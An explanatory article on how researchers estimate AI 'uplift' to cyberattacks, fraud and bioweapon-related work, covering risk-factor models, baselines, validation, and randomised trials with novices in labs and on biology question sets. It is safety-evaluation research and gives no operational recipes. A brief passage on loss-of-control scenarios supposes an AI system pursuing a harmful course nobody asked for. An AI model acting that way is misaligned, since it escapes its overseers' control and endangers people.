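# Measuring how AI changes the outcome of a dangerous activity, and validating the models that estimate it

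## What it means to measure the effect of AI on a dangerous activity

An AI system can help a person do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, running a fraud or making a biological weapon. Some systems can also carry out parts of the work themselves. Researchers call the change in the outcome caused by access to the system *uplift*. They measure it against a *baseline*, which is the situation without the system. Uplift can be zero or even negative, because someone who trusts a wrong answer may end up further from the goal than someone who didn't use the system.

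Companies and regulators want such estimates because they have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Many large developers publish safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these typically cover a few severe and irreversible risks and set thresholds at which a developer may pause until it has sufficient safeguards. Some thresholds already include a comparison. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites Amazon's framework, which depended on whether a model gave material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, and Meta's, which depended on whether a model would uniquely enable a harmful scenario.

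The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to modelling each large-scale risk from their most capable models and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. They may express these estimates as a percentage range and a sum in euros, or only as a word such as "moderate". The evaluation methods the code lists include human uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI.

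### Two worlds, one of them unseen

An uplift figure compares a world in which a certain set of people has access to the AI system with one that is the same except for that access and its consequences. Only one of these worlds ever happens, so nobody can observe both. The unobserved one is the world with the system before a release, and the world without it afterwards.

Comparing outcomes before and after an AI model's release does not show what would have happened without it. Suppose that a company releases a model in January and the number of successful frauds reported rises by a fifth over the next twelve months. Banks may have relaxed a check during that time, or victims may have become more willing to report fraud. The rise would combine the effects of such changes with any effect of the model. A trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model,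 so that each group shows, on average, what would have happened to the other group under the opposite condition.

Researchers agree more on the idea than on the vocabulary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contradictory definitions of "uplift". A paper from the research institute RAND counted any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute tied the word to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely used the word, meant the change from one model version to the next. The guidelines also distinguish "uplift", which suggests improvement, from "treatment effect", the statistical term for a change in either direction. Uplift in the neutral sense used above is a treatment effect.

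An uplift figure depends on more than the model. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk over time, defines risk as the expected size of the harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period, and notes that this risk may change with deployment conditions even if the model stays the same. A complete statement of uplift therefore specifies the system, the people, the activity, the period and the baseline.

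### Four things AI can change

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the risk of deliberate misuse into four quantities, or *risk factors*. Their work at the organisation SaferAI mostly concerns cyberattacks, but the split is general:

annual expected harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

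AI can affect each factor in a different way. It may increase the number of actors by drawing in people who previously lacked the skill, or speed up preparation so that each actor tries more often. It may also help with a step where attempts usually fail, or increase the damage from a success, for instance by helping an extortionist obtain a larger ransom. Murray and colleagues separate the number of actors from the number of attempts because the incentive to attack and the speed of attacking are different, and experts can judge each more easily on its own.

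An invented example shows how modest changes combine.

| Risk factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Expected successes per year | 1.0 | 2.88 | 2.88 |

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year without AI, with one success on average, and 36 attempts a year with AI, with 2.88 successes on average. An experiment that gave a fixed group of people one attempt each at a fixed task would find only the increase in the success rate, from 5% to 8%, a factor of 1.6. It could not detect changes in how many people try or how often they try, because the experimenters set both. If each success also did 25% more harm with AI, expected harm per year would be 3.6 times as high as without it.

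The total increase of 1.88 expected successes cannot be divided definitively among the three factors. Changing only the actors adds 0.2, changing only the attempts adds 0.5, and changing only the chance of success adds 0.6, for a sum of 1.3. The remaining 0.58 comes from the changes happening together, because the extra attempts also have the higher chance of success.

The 8% also has to be the average over all 36 attempts. The ten original actors might succeed in 9% of their attempts and the two newcomers, who are less skilled, in 3%. That gives 2.7 plus 0.18 successes, which is again 2.88. A researcher who tested only experienced people would measure 9% and would overstate the total by applying that rate to everyone. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, which does not capture how a higher chance of success may itself attract more actors.

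Expected harm is an average over many possible years, so it doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If the attempts in the example are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from 64% to 95%, a much smaller proportional change than the factor of 2.88. Someone worried about any success at all would look at that chance. A hundred incidents costing $1 million each and a 1% chance of a single $10 billion disaster have the same expected cost, $100 million. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the expected value insufficient because a risk-averse decision maker gives more weight to the extremes. She prefers to describe a risk by the chances that losses will exceed various levels.

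### Measures that rank the same systems differently

Suppose researchers have tested AI system A with novices and AI system B with trained specialists, giving each group a task that suits its members. The figures are again invented.

| Measure | System A (novices) | System B (specialists) | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, without → with AI | 2% → 8% | 40% → 60% | |
| Risk difference | 6 percentage points | 20 percentage points | B |
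| Risk ratio | 4.0 | 1.5 | A |
| Time per attempt | 30 → 20 days | 12 → 6 days | A in days, B as a share |
| Cost per attempt | $10,000 → $8,000 | $30,000 → $25,000 | B in dollars, A as a share |

The *risk difference* is the probability with AI minus the probability without it, and the *risk ratio* is the probability with AI divided by the probability without it. The two measures rank systems A and B differently here because A's baseline is 2% and B's is 40%. If the baselines were the same, both measures would rank the systems in the same order. When the baseline is low, a small increase in probability can produce a large ratio. When the baseline is 40%, the ratio can't exceed 2.5, because the probability can't exceed 100%.

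The absolute change usually matters more than the relative change for judging harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that if heart attacks and shark attacks each killed 5% more people, heart attacks would account for far more of the extra deaths. But the risk difference in a trial is a change per attempt, and the ranking of two systems can reverse when the number of attempts is taken into account. If 1,000 novices and 50 specialists each tried once, system A would add 60 successes and system B only 10.

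In the four-factor formula, savings of time and money mostly affect the number of attempts, since an attacker who needs half the time can try again sooner. Some researchers prefer to measure these savings directly. Murray and colleagues describe how Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) identified the steps that take at least 10% of a cyberattack's total resources and estimated how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Murray and colleagues chose to measure probability instead, because a single measure of resources has to convert time, money and knowledge into one another, though they concede that such a measure may give a simpler notion of uplift. It is hard to substitute one measure for the other. Saving six days adds no harm if the attacker was never short of time, but it may add a great deal if an attempt has to finish before the defenders repair a weakness.

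### Choosing the baseline

The world without "the AI system" could be defined in several ways. It might contain no modern AI, only the textbooks, colleagues and ordinary software that people used before. Experiments often use a narrower version in which the comparison group has only internet search. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the typical comparison in studies of weapons and cyber risks. The baseline could instead include every AI system already on the market.

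If people succeed in 5% of attempts with internet search, 9% with existing AI systems and 10% with a new model, the new model's uplift is five percentage points over internet search and one point over existing AI systems. A government can use the five-point figure to see how much more dangerous the activity has become since AI arrived. The one-point figure is more useful to a company estimating what its own release would add, provided that the people concerned have the older systems and know how to use them.

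Researchers call such a difference from a chosen baseline *marginal risk*, and the total *absolute risk*. The term "marginal risk" spread through a dispute over open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that the right question was how much additional risk society bears from open models relative to existing technologies, closed models or another reference point, and that demonstrations of what an open model could do had not established this. For example, an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet.

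Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the added risk from open models. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties. The researchers used these steps to assess seven earlier analyses, each of a different kind of misuse, and found several incomplete. They concluded that these studies by themselves had not shown an increase in risk, not that the risks were absent or the analyses flawed.

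Two parts of the paper's argument still hold. First, it accounts for defences. An email filter that catches fraudulent messages whoever wrote them reduces what AI adds, and defenders can use AI too, so the scenario with the AI system should include both. Second, it calls for a real comparison for restricted release as well, because the safeguards on a closed model can fail. The biological evidence is more dated. The paper cites two studies from 2024 which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the relevant information compared with the internet, and those results apply to the models of that time.

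Critics have since questioned the baseline itself. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The reasoning is that if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on one's own model achieve little. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if harm does not grow with the number of users, as it does with bad health advice, and if the models are no more dangerous in combination than alone. A company would also have to know how capable its rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, and companies struggle to establish even how capable their own models are. They draw a comparison with aviation, where a company could not expect to persuade a regulator that it may relax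 its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

If each new model is compared only with its predecessors, small increases in risk can also add up unnoticed over time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that a company or regulator needs a fixed limit on tolerable risk before it can use marginal risk safely. That seems right, and it is compatible with the argument by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, since an evaluator can report uplift against both a world without AI and the present market without losing any information.

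Practice falls well short of this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they meant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that baselines range from human performance to a company's own previous model, and that organisations share no common baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that most evaluations of open models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools.

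A study must also define the world *with* AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion to the SaferAI method, compares a baseline with no significant use of AI to a case in which every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. If AI helps attackers and some of them do not yet use it, the estimated increase in risk will be higher than the actual increase so far.

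### When the AI system is the actor

So far we have considered a person who carries out the dangerous activity with help from an AI system. The comparison still works when the person hands over more of the work, for instance by giving a goal to an AI agent (a system that plans and takes steps with software tools) and leaving it to run. That person could have tried without the agent, so the same person without AI is still a sensible baseline. But the probability of success now depends more on the agent and its tools than on the person's skill, which makes tests of the agent alone more informative.

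AI agents may also be able to make more attempts than people can. Ten attempts by skilled people, each with a 10% chance of success, yield one expected success, while 200 attempts by an agent at 1% each yield two. If an evaluation measures only the success rate per attempt, its finding that the agent is ten times worse than a skilled person will be accurate but will leave out the larger risk created by the number of attempts.

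Loss-of-control scenarios, in which an AI system pursues a harmful course that nobody asked for, are different. Murray and colleagues note that these scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense, because the event could not occur without the AI system. With a baseline probability of zero, the risk ratio is undefined and the risk difference equals the whole probability of the event. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore recommends marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and not for those that it creates.

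### Verification and validation

Nobody can observe both worlds, so most estimates come from a model, which can be as simple as the four-factor formula with numbers filled in. *Verification* means checking that the model computes its equations correctly, and *validation* means checking that it represents the real activity well enough for its intended use.

A spreadsheet that multiplies 12 actors, 3 attempts and 8% to get 2.88 passes a small verification test. Verifying the formula would not reveal that someone had entered attempts per month in a column meant for attempts per year, because the arithmetic would still be right. Validation requires evidence from outside the model. For example, Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts ten times the damage of the no-AI baseline and consistent yearly records of harm show no effect, its builders should review their estimates and variables.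 They see this as an argument for numerical forecasts, since a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

Records of harm help less when successes are rare. In the invented example, AI nearly triples the expected number of successes. If attempts are independent, about one year in five would still bring at most one success with AI, compared with about three years in four without it. A single year with so few successes is therefore weak evidence against the model. Murray and colleagues also report a shortage of data on harm that anyone can link directly to AI.

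Modellers therefore rely on partial checks. To check the baseline of a cyberattack model, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities. They had secretly replaced three of them, and the written reasons for those three, with false ones. The expert objected to all three. This gives some confidence that expert review catches bad inputs, but the test had only one reviewer and three planted errors. It also cannot establish that the other nine values were right, because an expert and a modeller may share a mistaken belief.

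How much validation a model needs depends on its use. A model may be good enough to show which step of an attack defenders should make harder, because that only requires ranking the steps correctly, but far too rough to show that expected damage stays below a fixed sum per year.

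## Randomised trials of hands-on laboratory work

A trial with human participants can directly measure one factor of the four-factor formula, the chance that an attempt succeeds. For biological risks, researchers use a *stand-in task*, which is harmless but needs skills similar to those of the dangerous task. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, but unlike written exams, they can test whether a person can turn advice into a working result at the bench.

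### Why random assignment identifies the effect of AI

For each participant, write Y(1) for the result with AI and Y(0) for the result without it, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A trial reveals only one of the two for each person, but it can still estimate the average difference:

average effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

If participants chose their own group, the comparison could mislead, because well-prepared people might be keener to use AI and would have succeeded more often anyway. Random assignment stops preparation, talent, patience and any other trait, even one the researchers never measured, from influencing who gets the AI. Each group is then a random sample of all participants, so the success rate with AI estimates the average of Y(1), and the success rate without it estimates the average of Y(0).

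Chance can still place more of the talented people in one group. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials. They often add a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists many ways a trial can lose that advantage later. People in the comparison group may use AI secretly, or get its answers from someone in the other group. More people may drop out of one group than the other, or a company may update its model halfway through. Participants know whether they have AI, and those without it may become discouraged or try harder to compete. The document's 33 guidelines draw on long practice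 in medicine, psychology and economics, but nobody has yet tested whether following this set improves AI studies.

### Choosing the outcome in advance

A laboratory trial produces dozens of numbers that someone could present as the result. If AI has no effect and researchers test twelve independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 46%. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering the trial, which means publishing a dated plan that names the main outcome and the analysis before they collect data. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can see which tests they planned in advance.

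The guidelines recommend that researchers choose a single main outcome and state in advance how large an effect would matter in practice. They also recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives could set a bad precedent in a young field.

### Access to AI and skilled use of it

Trial analysts normally compare everyone in the AI group, including people who hardly used the AI, with everyone in the other group. If 80 of 100 people in the AI group use it, and using it raises their chance of success by 10 percentage points, the success rate of the whole group rises by 8 points, which is the effect of *access*.

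Leaving out the 20 non-users would undo the random assignment. They may be the least motivated people, or the most confident, and the comparison group contains similar people whom nobody can identify and remove. It is safer to divide the 8 points by the 80% who used the AI. This recovers the 10-point effect among users, provided that being assigned to the AI group changed people's results only through their use of AI. The guidelines recommend the effect of access as the main result and the effect among users as a check.

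Neither figure measures skilled use. Someone who types a vague question and accepts the first answer counts as a user, just like someone who knows how to question a model and test its replies. The effect of access is the right quantity for predicting what ordinary novices would do with a newly released model, but it may greatly underestimate the effect on a few determined people who would spend months learning to use it well.

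### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of the 153, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

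The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and read discussion forums but not post in them. Firewalls blocked AI tools and messaging. The trial tested models without safety classifiers, the filters companies use to block dangerous questions. Everyone took the same four-hour course in using AI before random assignment to a group, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups.

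The participants attempted five tasks that together represented making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that causes no disease and kept each task's materials biologically unrelated to those of the others. They gave the participants goals but no protocols. Participants had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The preregistered main outcome was success at all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production.

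Two couriers who had no part in the analysis collected the samples under code names. The scientists who judged the samples received those from both groups mixed together and did not know who had used AI. Four people in the internet group later admitted that they had occasionally used AI, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

The trial departed from a fixed plan in two ways that affect how to interpret its results. First, the AI group received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out in August, although the guidelines recommend keeping to one version. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to the latest models as they changed, which resembles real life but means that nobody can attribute the result to a particular model. Second, the researchers lowered the threshold for success at virus production by a factor of five after the study had ended, because they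 had supplied too little material for the original one. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

The success rates below come from the paper and from the summary in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (handling tiny volumes of liquid) | 78% | 82% |
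| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people completed the core sequence without AI and four completed it with AI. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Pilot tests had led the researchers to expect a large benefit, and outside forecasters also expected one.

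No single task showed a significant difference among all 153 participants. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates for cell culture were 80% with AI and 63% without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues conclude that AI improved performance on this task, but the evidence would be more fairly described as suggestive. The lower p-value depends on removing 25 people after randomisation, the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, and both p-values are well above 0.005.

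Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers later fitted a Bayesian statistical model to all five tasks at once. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant ability, and it pulls a noisy estimate for one task towards the average of the others. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimated ratio is 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). Given the model and its starting assumptions, each ratio has a 95% probability of lying within its interval.

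The pooled estimate uses more of the data than a comparison of four people with five, but it was not preregistered. It also assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks. In the participants' conversations, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave wrong sequences and materials for cloning, which casts some doubt on that assumption.

### Why rare successes make a trial weak

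The *power* of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To compare a success rate p₁ with a success rate p₂, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. If AI doubles the success rate from 6% to 12%, the term in square brackets is 0.0564 + 0.1056 = 0.162, the squared difference is 0.0036, and n is about 350 people per group, or 700 in total. Detecting a doubling from 30% to 60% would take only about 40 people per group.

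In a group of 76 people, a 6% success rate is four or five successes and a 12% rate is about nine. Chance alone typically moves each count by two or three, so it could explain a gap of four or five.

The required group size also depends on the statistical test. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. This lowers the number needed to detect a rise from 6% to 12% to about 280 per group. A two-sided test at the guidelines' significance threshold of 0.005 raises it to about 600.

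Based on their pilot tests, Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the success rate without AI was 6.6%, about a third of what they had assumed. They calculate that at this baseline the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

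The obvious remedy, recruiting more people, is difficult. In personal reflections published by the research organisation METR, a co-author of the trial says that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The co-author regards skilled staff as a tighter constraint than money.

### What the Active Site result rules out

The risk difference is more informative here than the risk ratio. A standard calculation from the counts of four and five gives a 95% interval from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. The trial is therefore strong evidence that access to mid-2025 models did not give these novices a rise close to the 21.6 points the researchers had planned for.

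The Active Site result does not rule out a smaller rise. An increase from 6.6% to 13% lies within the interval and would about double the number of successes if many people tried. A finding of "no significant difference" does not mean there is no difference. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need to set a margin in advance and check that the whole interval falls within it. The Active Site result would fail that check with a margin of five percentage points either way.

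The trial also covers only part of the activity. Participants did not buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, because later models, better tools or more practised users could raise it. Applying the result to the real activity also assumes that success at stand-in tasks carries over. The co-author writing for METR thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory.

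### Recording more than success and failure

When few participants succeed, researchers can record how far people get and what goes wrong. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, based on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees without laboratory experience spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1.

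On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group completed all three days. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still arise about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for two people in the internet group and three in the AI group. Staff helped participants who were stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. The task was also too easy to show much, because uplift is hard to detect when most people succeed without AI.

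Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people and settings vary too much. They recommend that researchers count the number and type of mistakes at each stage and treat direct observation of the participants as an equally important result. In their own preparatory sessions, they watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, which repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

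They also recommend dividing the work into independent segments, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. The Active Site trial shows why this would help. Its participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so the success rate for virus production depends on both how many people got that far and how well they then did.

Richer measurement is worthwhile, but it doesn't remove the need for hypothesis tests. Random assignment is designed to deal with variation between people. Observers can explain how an AI system helps or misleads a novice, but they need a large enough comparison to tell how much difference it makes overall. More detailed records also give researchers more outcomes to analyse, which makes it more important to choose the main ones in advance.

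In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who fails an early step also counts as failing every later step in that task, so an early lead can carry through to the end. The researchers therefore also treated the furthest step each person reached in a task as a single outcome. On that analysis, the probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The results most likely mean that AI made it easier to start and to advance, with no clear effect on finishing within eight weeks.

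### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The low success rates in the AI group have two possible explanations. Participants may have lacked *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by doing, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. In that case, improving the written advice would make little difference. Or the models may have given bad advice, in which case newer models could raise success rates a great deal.

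Hong and colleagues found some support for the first explanation. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique that text only describes. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group also became less convinced that the models were helping them, while more of the internet group came to think that AI would have helped.

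Participants in the AI group varied widely in how much they used the models. Some hardly used them, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, but this is weak evidence that more use doesn't help, because participants chose how much to use the models and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

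In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue for the second explanation. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they studied the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task. They focused on how participants chose DNA pieces and a method for joining them, a decision that needed no manual skill.

The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group had an approach that could have worked. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination of pieces, and another four combined the right pieces with the wrong method. The original analysis had suggested that almost everyone had chosen the right pieces, because 60 people requested materials and 56 of those requests included the correct ones. Only 12 people produced the right result, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the hands-on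 work. But many participants had also requested incorrect pieces.

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA pieces in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 ended with an approach that could not succeed. Of the 29 with a workable approach, 12 succeeded, which is 41%, or 21% if the denominator is the original 56. These results weaken the claim that novices failed mainly for lack of manual skill.

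Some people may have misread good advice or ignored it, so the count of 31 doesn't directly measure how often the advice was wrong. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that wrong advice was frequent in the conversations. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

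Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models avoid several consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift. The inference is reasonable, but better advice on the old questions is not a substitute for that trial.

If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had used a workable approach, and 41% of them had succeeded, the group would have had about 25 successes at cloning instead of 12. Its success rate would have been 32%, against 18% in the internet group. This assumes that the 31 people with an unworkable approach were as skilled at lab work as the other 29. They may well have been less skilled, since choosing correctly despite bad advice takes some understanding, and the rate would then be lower than 32%.

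Testing a new model on an old question also measures only the model's answer. It can't show whether the participant would have believed the answer, what they would have asked next or whether they would have carried out the work correctly. The first better reply would have changed the rest of the conversation. Finally, the test has no new comparison group. A second trial would draw new participants at random for both groups, and people in 2026 may be more used to working with AI than those who took part in 2025.

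### The UK institute's laboratory findings

British government researchers have reported larger effects. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers the institute's tests since November 2023. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus from its genetic material as those using only the internet. It tested this capability in a real laboratory. The institute also reports from internal studies that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

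These findings are compatible with the Active Site result. Writing a feasible protocol is an early stage, and that trial's AI group also seemed to do better at the early stages. A large effect on the written plan can lead to only a small effect on the finished product if most people fail later for other reasons.

As with any risk ratio, the importance of a ratio of almost five depends on the success rate without AI. Showing that novices *can* succeed with AI does not by itself establish uplift, since five people in the Active Site trial completed the core sequence without AI. Active Site published its registered plan and analysis code, so outsiders can check how it reached its numbers more easily than they can for internal studies.

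### Trials with newer models

No public laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models on novices. The nearest randomised evidence comes from a computer task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot did not measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI, and the task involved no laboratory skill.

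The same design could work in laboratory trials. A researcher who co-authored the Active Site trial notes that most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. Time is the larger difficulty, since four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and a developer usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The researcher therefore proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies apply to each model in between.

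That schedule works only if the company can correct a mistake after release. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. But it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so for open-weight models the trial would have to come before the release.

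## Experiments on written and computer tasks, with people and with AI alone

People can answer a written question or finish a programming task in hours, while a laboratory trial takes months, so researchers can cover more subjects and repeat the tests when new models come out. But getting a correct answer on a screen is only one part of a dangerous activity, and these experiments don't test the rest.

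### Novices on hard biology questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. The data company Scale AI ran the study with SecureBio. In one condition participants had only the internet, and in the other they could also use several leading mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

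One group of ten participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI. The other group of 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program in Python. Most of them did a single long computer task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to do it with or without AI.

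When each person alternates between tasks with and without AI, researchers can compare people with themselves, so differences in talent matter less. But someone may learn a fact or a method from the AI and use it in the next task without AI, which would make the measured effect too small.

Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task, a multi-part virology design problem. Four of the results follow.

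| Task | Time limit | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper that describes the underlying method, and they suspect that this removed much of what AI could have contributed. If so, much of AI's benefit on such a task comes from finding the right source, and the measured uplift will be small when the comparison group already has it.

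Zhang and colleagues estimate an overall odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), though they describe it as novices with AI being 4.16 times more accurate. The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The same analysis estimates that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a risk ratio of about 3.4 and a risk difference of about 12 percentage points.

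The gap between the risk ratio and the odds ratio grows as success becomes more common. If the scores for the coding task in the table were success rates, the risk ratio would be 4.7 and the odds ratio 17.5. Using an odds ratio as a risk ratio in the four-factor formula will therefore overstate the effect.

The scoring rule can also turn a modest improvement in judgement into a much larger improvement in score. In three of the eight sets, people have to pick out every correct statement in a list, and an answer counts only if the whole selection is right. Suppose a question has five statements and a participant judges each one correctly 55% of the time, independently of the others. The whole answer will be right 5% of the time. If AI raises the rate per statement to 70%, the whole answer will be right 17% of the time, more than three times as often.

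Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each selection needed to become correct, and people with AI again did better, with selections that needed fewer changes. The benefit therefore doesn't depend entirely on strict marking, although its size partly does. Strict marking suits an activity in which one wrong choice ruins the attempt, but it is much less suitable when people notice their mistakes and try again.

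The ten people without a scientific background supplied most of the answers. Two people attempted each of 188 questions and one person attempted each of another 18, which makes about 390 answers. Even with that many answers, ten people are too few to show much about how novices differ from one another. Some participants in both groups had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have used AI better than most novices would.

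On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. Extra time alone doesn't explain the novices' score, since novices without AI had just as long and scored 5.1%, but the experts might still have done better with more time.

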